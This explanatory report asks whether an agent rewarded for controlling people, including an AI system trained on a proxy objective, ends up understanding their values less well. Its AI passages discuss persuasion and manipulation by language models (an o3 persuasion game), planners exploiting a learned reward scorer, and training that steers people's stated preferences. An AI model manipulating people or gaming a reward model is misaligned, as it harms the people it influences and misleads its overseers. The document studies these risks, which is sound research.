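# Does seeking control over others degrade an agent's model of them?

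## What the question asks and what would count as an answer

To control other people, an agent (a person, an institution or an AI system) has to predict them to some extent, but trying to control them may distort what it learns about them. Researchers in social psychology, economics, control theory and machine learning study how controlling people relates to understanding them.

Whether seeking control over others degrades an agent's model of them is several questions, and an answer to one may not apply to the others. Suppose a call-centre supervisor can dismiss an operator and wants him to keep to the company's script. She listens in on some of his calls, and a light on his desk comes on when she does. In most call centres, supervisors hear only a small fraction of the calls (Schweitzer, Ho and Zhang, 2018, *How Monitoring Influences Trust*). After a year, she would say she knows him well.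 If she is wrong, the cause could be her authority over him, her wish that he obey, or the listening itself. Whether she is wrong also depends on what "knowing him" means.

### Having power, wanting control, exercising control

Here the supervisor is the controller and the operator is the target. Her power is her capacity to determine what happens to him, whether or not she uses it. This is close to the usual definition of power in social psychology, "outcome control", which Overbeck (2010) explains in *Concepts and Historical Perspectives on Power*. That definition treats power as a potential, distinct from actual influence. Overbeck also describes an older distinction between fate control, which is control over another person's outcomes, and behaviour control, which is control over their actions. The supervisor has fate control because she has the right to dismiss the operator. Whether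 she also has behaviour control depends on how much he minds losing the job.

*Power motivation revisited* (2009), a handbook chapter first published in 1992, defines the power motive as the desire to have impact on other people. It separates this desire from roles that permit power, skill at using power and the feeling of having it. Because that definition also covers inspiring and nurturing people, this report uses "control-seeking" more narrowly, to mean having the goal that others act as one wants. The goal can be final, as when a supervisor enjoys being obeyed, or instrumental, as when a supervisor only needs a good report from their own boss.

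Finally, exercising control is something the controller does, such as listening in, threatening, paying a bonus or choosing what the target sees. It often comes without the other two. A swindler wants control and exercises it without authority, while a supervisor who inherits a monitoring system exercises control she never sought. The distinction matters because experiments on power tend to give outcome control, which is easy to manipulate in a laboratory, to some participants and withhold it from others. Their results therefore bear much more directly on holding power than on wanting control.

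### Three things a model can be right about

The supervisor's model of the operator is whatever leads her to expect some things of him and not others. It can be accurate about any of these: his induced behaviour, which is what he does while she is acting on him; his undisturbed behaviour, which is what he would do if she did not act on him; and his values, which are what he cares about, as distinct from what he does, says or can be brought to do.

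Invented numbers show how far apart these can be. Suppose the operator keeps to the script on 95 of every 100 calls that the supervisor hears and on 60 of every 100 that she doesn't. Her model of him is simply that he keeps to the script, which is right for 95% of the calls in her records. If she listens to one call in ten, it is right for 0.1 × 95 + 0.9 × 60 = 63.5% of all his calls. She can't detect the shortfall from her records, because they contain only the calls she heard.

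Neither figure is evidence about his values. He may keep to the script because he thinks it helps the callers or because he needs the job, and both explanations predict the same conduct on a monitored call. They predict different choices when he can choose freely and the choice has no consequences for him. Suppose the supervisor predicts which of two options the man prefers in a hundred such choices, and is right 50 times, no better than chance. The options might be a solved complaint or a quick call, or a later start or a longer lunch. The same model of him then scores 95 and 60 on the earlier measures and 50 on this one. His undisturbed behaviour doesn't directly reveal his values either, since he may drop the script at the end of a shift because he is tired, even if he thinks well of it.

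Schweitzer and colleagues found a gap much like the one between the first two figures. They distinguish compliance, which is doing what another party wants when that party can see and retaliate, from trustworthiness, which is doing it unseen. In their first study, 80 pairs played a repeated game. One player, the trustor, began each round with five points and could pass some to a partner, the trustee. The points quadrupled on the way, and the trustee decided how many to send back. The trustor learned what the trustee had done immediately in monitored rounds, but only at the end of the experiment in unmonitored ones. Trustees who knew in advance whether a round was monitored cooperated in 88% of the monitored rounds and 35% of the unmonitored ones.

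A second study measured the trustors' model of their partners directly, in a simpler version of the game where the trustee either split the money evenly or kept it all. Before each round, the trustors in 24 pairs forecast what their partner would do and earned a small payment for each correct forecast. They were wrong 17% of the time in monitored rounds and 45% of the time in unmonitored ones, which is barely better than guessing. Of the errors in unmonitored rounds, 83% were too optimistic. Each additional act of compliance that a trustor saw raised the chance of an optimistic forecast for an unmonitored round by about six percentage points, so seeing more compliance made trustors more optimistic but no more accurate. The forecasting condition also asked trustors what they would do in their partner's place, a form of perspective-taking (considering what another person sees, knows, thinks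 or feels), but this did not significantly reduce their misplaced trust. In a third study, showing trustors how trustees in other pairs behaved when unobserved did not significantly reduce it either.

This is good evidence that a record of monitored behaviour can mislead the person who holds it, but it is not evidence about wanting control, because the experimenters imposed the monitoring on student participants without any trustor asking for it. The trustors also had the facts they needed to do better, since they knew which rounds were unmonitored and that their partners knew this too. The game did not measure what the trustees valued.

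Monitoring does not always push the error towards trust. In a 1958 experiment by Strickland, which Schweitzer and colleagues summarise, participants acting as supervisors trusted the less closely monitored of two fictitious subordinates more, though both had done similar work. Schweitzer and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the participants had different information. Strickland's supervisors knew that both subordinates had achieved similar results, so the one who had done so with less monitoring looked self-motivated. The trustors in the game had no such information about the unmonitored rounds.

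### The hypothesis

We need four terms to ask the question about AI systems as well as supervisors. An objective is what a system's developers set it to achieve, in a form a computer can score, such as the number of minutes people spend on an app. Training is the process by which the system learns from data. During training, a procedure repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside the system so that its outputs score better. Reward is the score an output earns during training. Alignment is the fit between what a system does with its abilities and what people intend or value. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis written with guidance from over 100 experts, defines misalignment as a propensity to use capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms. It lists as one source of misalignment an objective that is only an imperfect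 proxy for what the developer meant. Minutes on an app are such a proxy if the developer wanted people to be glad of the time they spent. As we use the term here, an AI system seeks control if training has rewarded it for getting people to act in a certain way and it now pursues that result. It doesn't have to want anything in the way a person does.

The hypothesis is that, given equal ability and the same amount of data, an agent rewarded for control ends up with a less accurate model of its targets' values than an agent rewarded for understanding them.

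The agents compared must have equal ability, which rules out comparing a brilliant swindler with a dull friend. They must also have the same number of observations, say a thousand calls each, but not necessarily the same observations, because the reward affects where an agent looks and what it does to the target meanwhile. Their models are judged by how well they capture the target's values. A controller that predicts the behaviour it induces very well is not a counterexample, since the hypothesis allows for that.

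An agent rewarded for understanding people's values will tend to understand them better than one rewarded for control, so a gap between them may look trivial. But the gap could close, since control may well require knowing what people value, and the controller would then learn it along the way. Failing to learn is also different from unlearning. A supervisor who never tried to find out what an operator cares about is merely ignorant, but one whose interference has changed the operator's conduct, or taught him to hide his opinions, may know less than a stranger who watched the same number of calls with no stake in them. To tell these cases apart, an experiment needs a third agent that is rewarded only for predicting what it observes, not for control or for understanding values. Seeking control has degraded the controller's model if that model is worse than the third agent's, whereas if the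 two are about equally good, the controller has merely failed to learn.

A convincing test would assign the rewards at random, so that agents who like control do not sort themselves into one group. It would also need a measure of values that the controller cannot influence. If an operator fills in a survey knowing that his supervisor will read it, his answers are still induced behaviour. Control can also change what people value, and a controller that has changed its target's values might describe the new ones very accurately. Researchers therefore have to measure values both before and after control is exercised, and state which of the two their conclusion concerns.

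Several mechanisms could make the hypothesis true:

- The controller pays less attention to the target, as some experiments on power suggest that powerful people do.
- It learns what bears on getting its way and leaves out the rest.
- Its own influence spoils its data, because the behaviour it records is partly its own doing.
- The people concerned conceal what they think from anyone who could use it against them.
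- The controller reduces its errors by steering, which means changing people so that they are easier to predict.

Steering can be benign. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports experiments in which researchers taught participants to state preferences in the way the researchers' algorithm already assumed people did. RLHF is a way of training AI systems on people's judgements. A last possibility is that those who are drawn to control read others badly to begin with. Seeking control would then correlate with poor understanding even if it did no harm, which is one more reason to assign the rewards at random.

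### The counter-thesis: manipulation demands insight

The opposite view is that a controller has to understand people better than others do, because otherwise it cannot influence them. The good regulator theorem, a 1970 result in control theory, seems to lend this some support. People often cite it as proof that whatever controls a system well must contain a model of it. For AI, the claim usually concerns theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe, want and feel. Street (2024), in *LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment*, finds that this ability could bring both opportunities and risks for alignment if chatbots and similar systems have it. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) calls theory of mind "dual-use", since manipulation and deception require it just as cooperation does, and holds that whether advanced AI would understand human values "was never in question". If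 that is right, an AI system that seeks control is dangerous because of how it uses its knowledge of people, and hopes or fears about its ignorance are irrelevant.

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets out the argument's central intuition. Someone who wants to persuade a friend to adopt a vegan diet benefits from knowing whether the friend cares about animals, the environment or time spent cooking. Persuasion of this kind plausibly needs a causal model of the target that predicts how a given statement would affect her.

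Moore and colleagues then built a game to test whether persuaders work that way. The target must choose among three policy proposals, each with effects on three things that the target may like, dislike or not care about. The target lacks four of the nine facts about these effects. The target initially prefers a proposal that the persuader does not want, and would switch to another unwanted one if the persuader revealed everything. To win, the persuader must reveal the right two facts without revealing all four. In one condition the persuader can see what the target knows and values, and in the other the persuader has to ask.

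The first target was a program that answered questions truthfully, volunteered nothing and responded only to facts that bore on its assigned values. When those values were hidden, OpenAI's o3 succeeded 6% of the time and human persuaders 29%. When they were shown, o3 rose to 65% and the humans fell to 22%. So o3, an April 2025 model that newer ones have since overtaken, could use a target's values when it was given them but was poor at finding them out. In the hidden condition it asked fewer questions than the humans did (4.7 per game against 6.1) and disclosed about twice as many facts. The counter-thesis that control requires insight holds up well against this target.

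People then replaced the program as targets, each playing a role with assigned values and able to earn a bonus for choosing in line with them. With the values hidden from the persuader, o3 now succeeded 51% of the time and human persuaders 34%. For comparison, random disclosure would win about 7.5% of games against the program. Neither o3 nor the human persuaders did significantly better when they could see the target's values. This casts some doubt on the idea that controlling people requires understanding what they care about. Moore and colleagues conclude that persuasion can be effective without explicit reasoning about the target's mind, for example through rhetoric.

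The result is only suggestive. Of 413 games, the researchers discarded 182 because the human target's first choice did not fit the assigned values, and after further exclusions they kept 184. The remaining targets may have inadvertently revealed their assigned values, giving o3 more information about them than it had about the program, which revealed little. Its failure with the program could also come from weak planning over several steps, as Moore and colleagues acknowledge. The game scores only whether the persuader succeeded, so testing the hypothesis would also require asking the persuader afterwards what the target valued and checking the answer.

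## Why control requires a model, and what that model can leave out

Moore and colleagues' game suggests that some persuaders succeed without using information about what their targets value. One game can't show whether controllers in general could do without a model of their targets. Several theorems relevant to that question make up the strongest case against the hypothesis.

### The good regulator theorem

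Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, asked whether the designer of a regulator, such as an airport's control tower, has to model what it regulates or whether a model is just one option. In their account, the system produces events S (the positions of the aircraft), the regulator produces events R (the tower's instructions), and the two together determine an outcome Z. They define regulation as successful when the outcome varies as little as possible, as measured by its entropy, H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z). Entropy is zero when the outcome is always the same and grows as the probabilities spread over more outcomes.

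In their proof, Conant and Ashby assume that the system's events have stable probabilities, and they describe a regulator by the probability that it gives each response to each event. They show that the simplest of the best regulators always gives the same response to the same event. Its responses are therefore a function of the system's events, h: S → R, and they call this function a model.

The call centre illustrates the proof. Suppose the operator is tired on half of his shifts, and the supervisor can either remind him about the script or leave him alone. He keeps to the script when tired only if she reminds him, and when rested only if she leaves him alone, because reminders then annoy him. If she leaves him alone whenever he is rested but tosses a coin to decide when he is tired, he keeps to the script on 75% of shifts and the entropy of the outcome is 0.81 bits. If she instead always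 reminds him when he is tired, he keeps to it on every shift and the entropy is zero.

The same argument applies in general. If a regulator mixes two responses to an event and they lead to different outcomes, it can lower the entropy of the outcomes by shifting probability towards the response whose outcome is already more common. The best regulators therefore mix only responses that lead to the same outcome. This mixing doesn't lower the entropy, so the simplest of the best regulators always respond to a given event in the same way.

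Conant and Ashby concluded that anyone who wants to regulate well must make a model, and that a brain must learn by modeling its environment to regulate successfully for survival. They allowed that a regulator could be equally good without being a model, but only if it was needlessly complex.

The proof supports much less than this. If reminders worked on the operator whether he was tired or rested, the best policy would be to remind him every time. That policy is a function of his state, so it counts as a model of him, even though a supervisor could follow it without knowing that he is ever tired. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) and *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) both object that the theorem allows trivial models of this kind. The definition of success is also odd, since an operator who never kept to the script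 would satisfy it by producing an outcome with zero entropy.

*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, a 2021 blog post by John Wentworth, points out another gap. The proof assumes that the regulator already sees the system's state, so the regulator has nothing to infer, and one that merely copied its input would count as a model. Wentworth considers Conant and Ashby's claim false if "making a model" means reconstructing a system's variables from partial information. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) adds that the theorem depends on premises that are very unlikely to hold in real-world settings.

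*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of the theorem that covers every good regulator, including those that can't fully observe their surroundings. An observer can always interpret such a regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them consistently with what it senses. But the beliefs may be trivial. The paper gives the example of a doorstop, which counts as a good regulator because it keeps a door open. An observer can attribute to it roughly the belief that the door is in a position where it will stay open, and this belief never changes. A detective, by contrast, can succeed only by changing beliefs as clues come in. Controllers of people range between these two. A guard who locks a gate needs to know very little about the people inside, while a swindler, more like the detective, has to keep revising beliefs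 about the victim.

### Competence across many goals and circumstances

Newer theorems avoid the problem by starting from what an agent can do. Richens and colleagues consider an agent that chooses each action based on a goal and the history so far. Its environment has a finite number of states, and each action changes the state with fixed probabilities. The agent sees the current state, has at least two actions, and can reach any state from any other. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between several such sequences, and its depth n is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence.

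The agent counts as competent if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can see which actions the agent picks for different goals can then estimate each of the environment's probabilities P with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

If a reminder works 80% of the time and the agent's failure rate δ is 10%, the error is at most 19 percentage points for goals of depth 11 and 6 points for goals of depth 101.

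The proof treats goals as bets. Suppose someone asks the supervisor to bet on whether more than r of the next 100 reminders will work. If reminders work 80% of the time, a competent supervisor bets yes when r is 60 and no when r is 90, and she switches at about 80. An onlooker who sees where she switches learns how often reminders work, even if the supervisor couldn't state the number herself.

Richens and colleagues tested the method in randomly generated environments with 20 states and 5 actions. They recovered accurate probabilities even from agents that failed completely at some goals, as long as the average failure rate was low. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) has since proved a version of the theorem that requires only good average performance. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem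 to agents that choose partly at random.

Richens and Everitt's theorem concerns changes of circumstance instead of changes of goal. They represent a decision problem as a network of variables linked by cause and effect. Some of these variables, together with the agent's decision, determine the agent's utility, or score. A change of circumstance is an outside intervention that sets or shifts one or more variables, and the agent knows which change has occurred. The agent's regret is the gap between its expected utility and the highest expected utility it could have achieved.

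If an agent chooses optimally after every such change, and after every random mixture of changes, then its choices determine the whole causal network among the variables that affect its utility, including variables it never observes. If the agent's expected utility falls slightly short of the optimum, its choices determine an approximate network, with errors that grow in proportion to the shortfall. The theorem requires that the best decision depend on the circumstances. It holds for almost all networks. The exceptions are finely tuned, such as a network in which a variable affects others without ever changing the expected utility.

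Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who sorts patients by risk and moves to a ward where every patient has had a new treatment. She can't make random decisions about these patients to see what happens. To keep making good decisions, she has to know how the treatment affects the underlying diseases and how the diseases cause the signs she can see.

The same reasoning gives the best argument that control requires knowledge of values. If what the operator cares about affects whether he keeps to the script, his values are among the causes of the supervisor's success. A supervisor who went on managing him well through pay cuts, new products and changes of staff would have to know what he values, as the doctor has to know about diseases she can't see. She would have learned it without taking any interest in him for his own sake. (Some biologists have argued along similar lines that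 mind-reading evolved because it helped animals to manipulate one another.)

Real controllers rarely meet the theorem's conditions, though. Richens and Everitt assume that the agent's decision has no effect on the environment, as when the doctor only sorts the patients, so their theorem doesn't formally cover anyone who influences people. They expect it to extend to such cases, since the assumption mainly simplifies the proofs. The agent must also cope with interventions on every variable in the network. The supervisor would have to choose well even if someone altered the operator's values and told her what had changed. If she copes only with the changes that call centres go through, her choices need not reflect the whole network. An agent with even a small amount of regret can also miss weak causes. The theorem also doesn't cover anything the operator cares about that never affects his calls.

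### What a single goal leaves out

A supervisor who only wants the operator to follow the script is very different from these agents. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) calculated how much information about the environment a single goal requires. They start with someone who knows nothing about an environment with n states and m actions, and ask how much that person learns from being told which policy is best for a given reward. A policy lists one action for each state, so there are mⁿ policies. Swapping the effects of actions can turn any environment where one policy is best into one where another is best, so each policy is best in an equal share of the possible environments. Learning which policy is best therefore provides exactly n log m bits of information, for any reward that depends only on the state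 and differs between at least two states.

In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, this comes to 20 × log₂ 5, or about 46 bits. A full description of the environment needs 20 × 5 × 19 = 1,900 separate probabilities, so an optimal policy for one goal contains about 1/40 of a bit per probability. The agent may know more than its policy contains, but its success at that one goal is no evidence that it does.

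Agents that care only about the next step need even less. Richens and colleagues proved that an agent can be optimal for every next-step goal while its choices reveal nothing about the size of any probability. The supervisor can get the operator through the next call by knowing that reminders work better than silence, without knowing how often either works.

Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which systems learn from reward, have turned this into a principle for building models. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, start from value functions. In this field, the "value" of a state is the future reward that an agent can expect from it, which has nothing to do with what a target cares about. For a policy π and a value function v, a model that predicts rewards r and transition probabilities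 p assigns each state s the number

Σₐ π(a|s) [ r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ p(s′|s, a) v(s′) ],

which is the expected reward for the next step plus the expected value of the state that follows, discounted by a factor γ. Two models are value equivalent, with respect to a set of policies and a set of value functions, if they give the same number in every state for every policy and function in those sets. An agent that plans with those policies and functions loses nothing by using either model, however much they differ in other respects. MuZero, a Google DeepMind system that learned chess and Go without starting from the rules, works in this spirit. Its model predicts rewards, values and good moves, and doesn't have to reproduce the positions on the board.

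Suppose that after a reminder the operator follows the script willingly 50% of the time, follows it resentfully 30% and drops it 20%. The supervisor scores both kinds of compliance 1 and a dropped script 0. A helper who cares how the operator feels scores willing compliance 1, resentful compliance −1 and a dropped script 0.

| | Willing | Resentful | Drops script | Expected score for the supervisor | Expected score for the helper |
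|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What really happens | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Model 1: he never resents it | 80% | 0% | 20% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Model 2: he always resents it | 0% | 80% | 20% | 0.8 | −0.8 |

The supervisor can plan equally well with the truth or with either false model, and she can never tell from her results which one she has. For the helper, the two false models are wrong by 0.6 and 1.0, and the second would lead him to stop sending reminders that do some good on balance.

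So a model can be badly wrong about people and still be perfect for controlling them. A model can also be accurate on average and still lead an agent that plans with it to perform badly. *Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) studied simulated robots that plan with a learned scorer, a model trained on people's judgements of which of two clips shows better behaviour. At each step, the robot generates 256 possible plans and gives more weight to those the scorer rates highly. The stronger the search, the more extra weight those plans get. The scorers matched 75% to 97% of the human judgements not used in training, but stronger search still cut the robots' true performance by up to 76%.

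In one task, the robot had to open a drawer, and the scorer had learned from 300 comparisons labelled by one of the researchers. The robot opened the drawer in all 20 runs with the gentlest search, but in none of 20 with harder search. A simpler robot that only imitated demonstrations opened it in all 10 of its runs.

The problem didn't show up in the accuracy figures because the scorer was tested on ordinary clips, whereas a planner that searches hard finds the unusual plans that the scorer overrates. Of the remedies that Bakshi and Bose tried, labelling the planner's own attempts helped most. Their scorer models what people want, not how they respond to influence, so the experiment doesn't compare a controller with a helper. It does show that we can't tell which of two agents has the better model of people from one overall accuracy figure. Each model has to be tested in the situations where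 the agent will use it, which for a model of values means choices in which values make a difference.

### What it is worth to know someone's values

A controller might learn others' values even if it doesn't need to. Whether it has a reason to do so depends on the value of information, which decision theorists define as an agent's expected payoff if it learns a fact before acting, minus its expected payoff if it acts without learning it.

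Suppose half of all operators care most about solving callers' problems, the other half care most about getting home on time, and whatever serves one kind fails the other. The supervisor has two levers. Lever A gets 80% of operators of either kind to keep to the script, and lever B gets 30%. She scores 1 for every operator who complies. If she doesn't know which kind an operator is, she uses A and expects 0.8 per operator. If she finds out, she still uses A and expects 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8, so she gains nothing from the information.

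A helper earns 1 for serving what the operator values and 0 for serving the wrong thing. He expects 0.5 if he guesses and 1 if he knows what the operator values, so the same information is worth 0.5 to him. If getting it takes a conversation that subtracts 0.05 from earnings, the helper will have the conversation and the supervisor won't.

The result doesn't depend on the two kinds of operator responding identically, as other response rates for the second kind show. This matters because real people with opposite values would hardly respond identically to everything, so the example may look contrived.

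| First kind's response to A and B | Second kind's response to A and B | Value of information to the supervisor | Value of information to the helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, 30% | 80%, 30% | 0 | 0.5 |
| 80%, 30% | 60%, 50% | 0 | 0.5 |
| 80%, 30% | 40%, 50% | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| 80%, 30% | 30%, 80% | 0.25 | 0.5 |

With rates of 60% and 50%, the two kinds respond quite differently, but A is still the better lever for both, so the supervisor gains nothing by telling them apart. Knowing which kind she is dealing with helps her only when it would change which lever she uses. Even when the two kinds respond in opposite ways, this information is worth half as much to her as to the helper.

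Moore and colleagues' game roughly measures the same quantity. Seeing the target's values helped o3 greatly against the program but not significantly against people. The human targets therefore resembled the operators in the first two rows more than those in the last, at least for the methods the persuaders used.

The example shows only that the reward for control gives an agent no reason to seek the knowledge, or to keep it if keeping it takes effort. A controller may still have that knowledge, either because it came across it without effort or because it had it from the start, as a language model does if it has already learned about people from text.

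Whether this counts as degradation depends on how the controller compares with an agent rewarded only for predicting what it observes. If both agents see only how operators respond to levers, and operators who care about callers respond the same way as those who care about getting home, neither agent can tell the two kinds of operator apart, and the controller has merely failed to learn. If both agents also hear what operators talk about between calls, the predictor gains by working out which operators care about which, because this helps it predict the talk. The controller gains nothing from the talk, and if it ignores it, it ends up with a worse model of the operators' values than the predictor's, even though the operators have hidden nothing and the controller's influence hasn't spoiled the data. Exercising control can also erase such differences from the data, but that is a separate problem.

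### Controllers with many goals

A defender of the counter-thesis can reply that real controllers want more than one thing. A supervisor who wants operators to follow the script this month may want them to work weekends next month and to train newcomers after that. She doesn't know which facts about the operators will be useful, so she should learn as much as she can.

*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* contains a proof along these lines. Wentworth's regulator receives information about a system and stores a summary of it. Later it learns which of many possible "games" it must play, then acts. The regulator stores as little information as it can while still playing every game optimally. Wentworth proves that, if the set of games is rich enough, the summary must be equivalent to the full probability distribution over the system's states, given the original information. The set is rich enough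 if, for any two summaries that imply different probabilities, the best play differs in at least one game. Grimm and colleagues reach a similar result for value equivalence. As they add policies and value functions, fewer models remain equivalent to the true one, until only the true one is left.

The reply is strong because a controller with more goals is more likely to need to tell the two kinds of operator apart. Suppose that each new goal independently has a 5% chance of requiring different levers for the two kinds. With 5 goals, the chance that at least one does is 23%, and with 50 goals it is 92%. People's values affect what they do in many situations, so a controller with wide enough ambitions will eventually have a use for knowing them. This also suggests that the controllers most likely to stay ignorant of those values are the ones with a single narrow objective, such as a sales target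 or minutes spent on an app.

But the kind of goal matters as well as the number. The supervisor's goals all concern operators' observable behaviour, while the helper's goal concerns something hidden, whether operators get what they care about. Cifuentes's theorem holds even when the agent can't see the true state of the world, but only because the goals refer to that state. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, an agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying world. Nayebi likewise notes that different hidden processes can produce the same observable behaviour on every goal up to a given depth, and that no theorem of this type can show that an agent must distinguish internal states that its goals never test.

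A supervisor can therefore add any number of goals of the form "operators are seen to do this" and still have no use for a distinction that shows only when she leaves them alone. The test of values in Section 1 is a free choice with no consequences for the person who makes it, and the supervisor has nothing to gain in that situation.

A controller can know exactly how often each of its actions works without knowing whose behavior the action changes. Suppose operators follow the script 80% of the time when their supervisor reminds them and 60% of the time when she doesn't. The reminder might cause 20% of operators to follow the script and deter none, or it might cause 40% to follow it and deter another 20% who would have followed it without the reminder. Both possibilities produce the same two rates. Nayebi proves more generally that an agent can know the exact probability of every outcome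 of every action without being able to tell what would have happened in the same case if it had acted differently. To identify the operators who follow the script only because of her reminders, the supervisor would need further assumptions about how each operator's behavior with a reminder relates to their behavior without one.

The reply is also weaker when the controller has more power. In the last row of the table, the two kinds of operator respond to A and B in opposite ways, and knowing which is which is worth 0.25 to the supervisor. Suppose she also has a third lever, a threat of dismissal, that works equally well on both kinds. If the threat works on 70% of them, she can expect 0.7 without knowing anyone's kind and 0.8 if she knows, so the information is worth only 0.1. If it works on 80% or more, the information is worth nothing. The same holds for every other goal on which the threat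 works as well as the best tailored lever, however many such goals she has. A supervisor with such a threat loses nothing by ignoring what each operator cares about, which she would have to find out if she couldn't dismiss anyone.

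## Whether holding power reduces attention to other people

Social psychologists have spent decades testing whether powerful people are worse at reading others, and their results conflict. A supervisor who can dismiss operators at will has little to gain from finding out what each of them cares about. She may still pay attention to them, since people learn a lot about each other without needing to. If she is conscientious, she may study them more closely because she is responsible for them.

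### Why power might make people inattentive

In a 1993 article, *Controlling Other People*, the social psychologist Susan Fiske argued that people pay attention to whoever controls what happens to them, because they want to predict it. An operator learns his supervisor's moods and what annoys her. She depends much less on any one operator, so she has less reason to study him. She may also be overloaded, since she has to keep track of many operators while each of them has only one supervisor. And if she has a dominant personality, she may not want to pay attention.

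Only the personality explanation involves wanting control. The explanations also make different predictions. If the cause is dependence, the supervisor should become more attentive once her bonus depends on the operators' opinion of her. If it is overload, a supervisor of thirty people should know each of them less well than a supervisor of three, however much power either has. If it is personality, giving power to people at random should change their attentiveness little on average.

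Laboratory experiments usually assign power at random and give each participant a single partner, so they can test the effect of dependence but provide almost no evidence about overload. Overload also falls partly outside the hypothesis, which compares agents with the same number of observations. A supervisor who has five hours a week to listen to calls can spend an hour on each of 5 operators, but only ten minutes on each of 30. She would know each of the 30 less well because she had heard less from them.

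Powerful people have more access to rewards and fewer people who can punish them. According to the approach-inhibition theory, which Keltner, Gruenfeld and Anderson published in 2003, they therefore look out for rewards, feel good, act with less restraint and rely more on quick, automatic judgements. People with little power watch for threats, feel worse, hold back and think more deliberately. For example, a supervisor who meets a new operator might classify him as a student and give him no more thought, while he carefully considers every word she says.

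Both accounts predict that powerful people will stereotype others more. *Power and Social Information Processing*, by Schmid Mast, Khademi and Palese, reviews several experiments in which they did. For example, powerful participants spent longer on information that fitted a stereotype and showed more automatic prejudice against minorities.

Stereotyping doesn't necessarily make a person less accurate, though. Suppose 70% of student operators care most about flexible hours. A supervisor who assumes this of every student is right 70% of the time. If she instead talks briefly to each student and relies on impressions that are right only 60% of the time, she becomes less accurate. Attention to individuals improves accuracy only when it yields better information than the category does. So whether powerful people are less accurate has to be tested separately.

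### What powerful people attend to

Some of the most direct evidence on attention comes from where people look. Psychologists calculate a "visual dominance ratio" by dividing the share of speaking time a person spends looking at a partner by the share of listening time spent doing so. If the supervisor looks at the operator 60% of the time both while speaking and while listening, her ratio is 1. If he looks at her 40% of the time while speaking and 80% while listening, his is 0.5. *Nonverbal Communication and the Vertical Dimension of Social Relations* (Hall, Latu and colleagues, 2013) reports that people of higher rank, expertise or assigned status consistently have higher ratios, which observers take as a sign of inattention. Powerful people don't look at others less overall. In the example, each person looks at the other for 60% of the conversation if they speak for equally long.

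Hall and colleagues also report that superiors talk more than subordinates, and that this difference is larger and more consistent than most other differences in their behaviour. A supervisor who does most of the talking hears less from the operator, so she learns less about him even if she listens well when he speaks.

Powerful people also seem to be selective about what they notice in others. Schmid Mast and colleagues describe research in which powerful people looked more closely than less powerful people for agency in others (being active, confident and good at reaching goals) and were less interested in warmth. In other experiments, they were more likely to see people as means to an end. They also projected more of themselves onto others. Participants who tended towards dishonesty or extraversion saw more of that trait in others when experimenters had made them feel powerful, and powerful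 people's judgements of others' emotions tended to match their own mood.

This is roughly the pattern we would expect if a controller learns only what helps it get its way. The pattern changes when people fear losing their power. Schmid Mast and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who held power illegitimately were quicker to spot anger in others than people who held it legitimately. That fits Fiske's argument, since someone whose position is insecure depends more on how others react. But people with illegitimate power also attended more to negative stereotypes, so the threat seems to have made them more alert to danger without making them more interested in others as individuals.

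Powerful people also tend to judge others more negatively, with a correlation of 0.29 in an earlier meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of results from many studies). This doesn't show that their judgements are less accurate, since a harsh judgement can be correct.

### The experiments that suggested a loss

The best-known evidence that power impairs people's understanding of others comes from *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, a 2006 article by Galinsky, Magee, Inesi and Gruenfeld. They used a technique called power priming, in which some participants wrote about a time when they had power over someone, and others wrote about one when someone had power over them. The idea is that remembering having power puts people in the same frame of mind as actually having it.

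In the first experiment, 57 participants drew a capital E on their foreheads. Someone who draws it so that it reads correctly from their own point of view has ignored how it looks to an onlooker. Of the participants who had written about having power, 33% drew it that way, compared with 12% of those who had written about someone else having power over them. If the groups were equal in size, that is a difference of about six people.

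In another experiment, Study 2a, 42 students imagined a bad meal at a restaurant that a colleague's friend had recommended. The colleague then e-mails the friend that the restaurant was "marvelous, just marvelous". The participants know about the meal and can tell that the message is sarcastic, but the friend has no way to tell. Participants rated how sincere the friend would think the message was, and the average rating was 3.74 in the high-power group and 4.84 in the low-power group. The high-power group apparently found it harder to set aside what they knew.

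The difference is 0.77 standard deviations (d = 0.77). If you picked one person at random from each group, the one from the low-power group would give the higher rating about 71% of the time.

In a third task, participants read emotions from photographs of faces, and those primed with power made more mistakes than a control group. Only this task measures interpersonal accuracy, which is how well judgements about people match an independent measure of their states or traits. The other two measure perspective-taking. A person can forget to draw the E for an onlooker and still know the onlooker well, and the friend who receives the e-mail is fictional, so there are no real states or traits to compare judgements against.

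### The replications

Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues (2016), in *Many Labs 3*, repeated ten psychology experiments with students at 20 universities in the United States and Canada and with an online sample. One was Galinsky and colleagues' Study 2a. Participants did the e-mail task on a computer, so the result does not test the forehead drawing.

Among 2,969 participants, the average rating was 3.75 in the high-power group and 3.80 in the low-power group (d = 0.03, 95% interval −0.04 to 0.10). On this estimate, a randomly chosen low-power participant gives a higher rating than a high-power one about 51% of the time. Even if the true difference were 0.10, the top of the interval, an experiment with 42 participants would produce a statistically significant result only about 6% of the time, compared with 5% if there were no difference.

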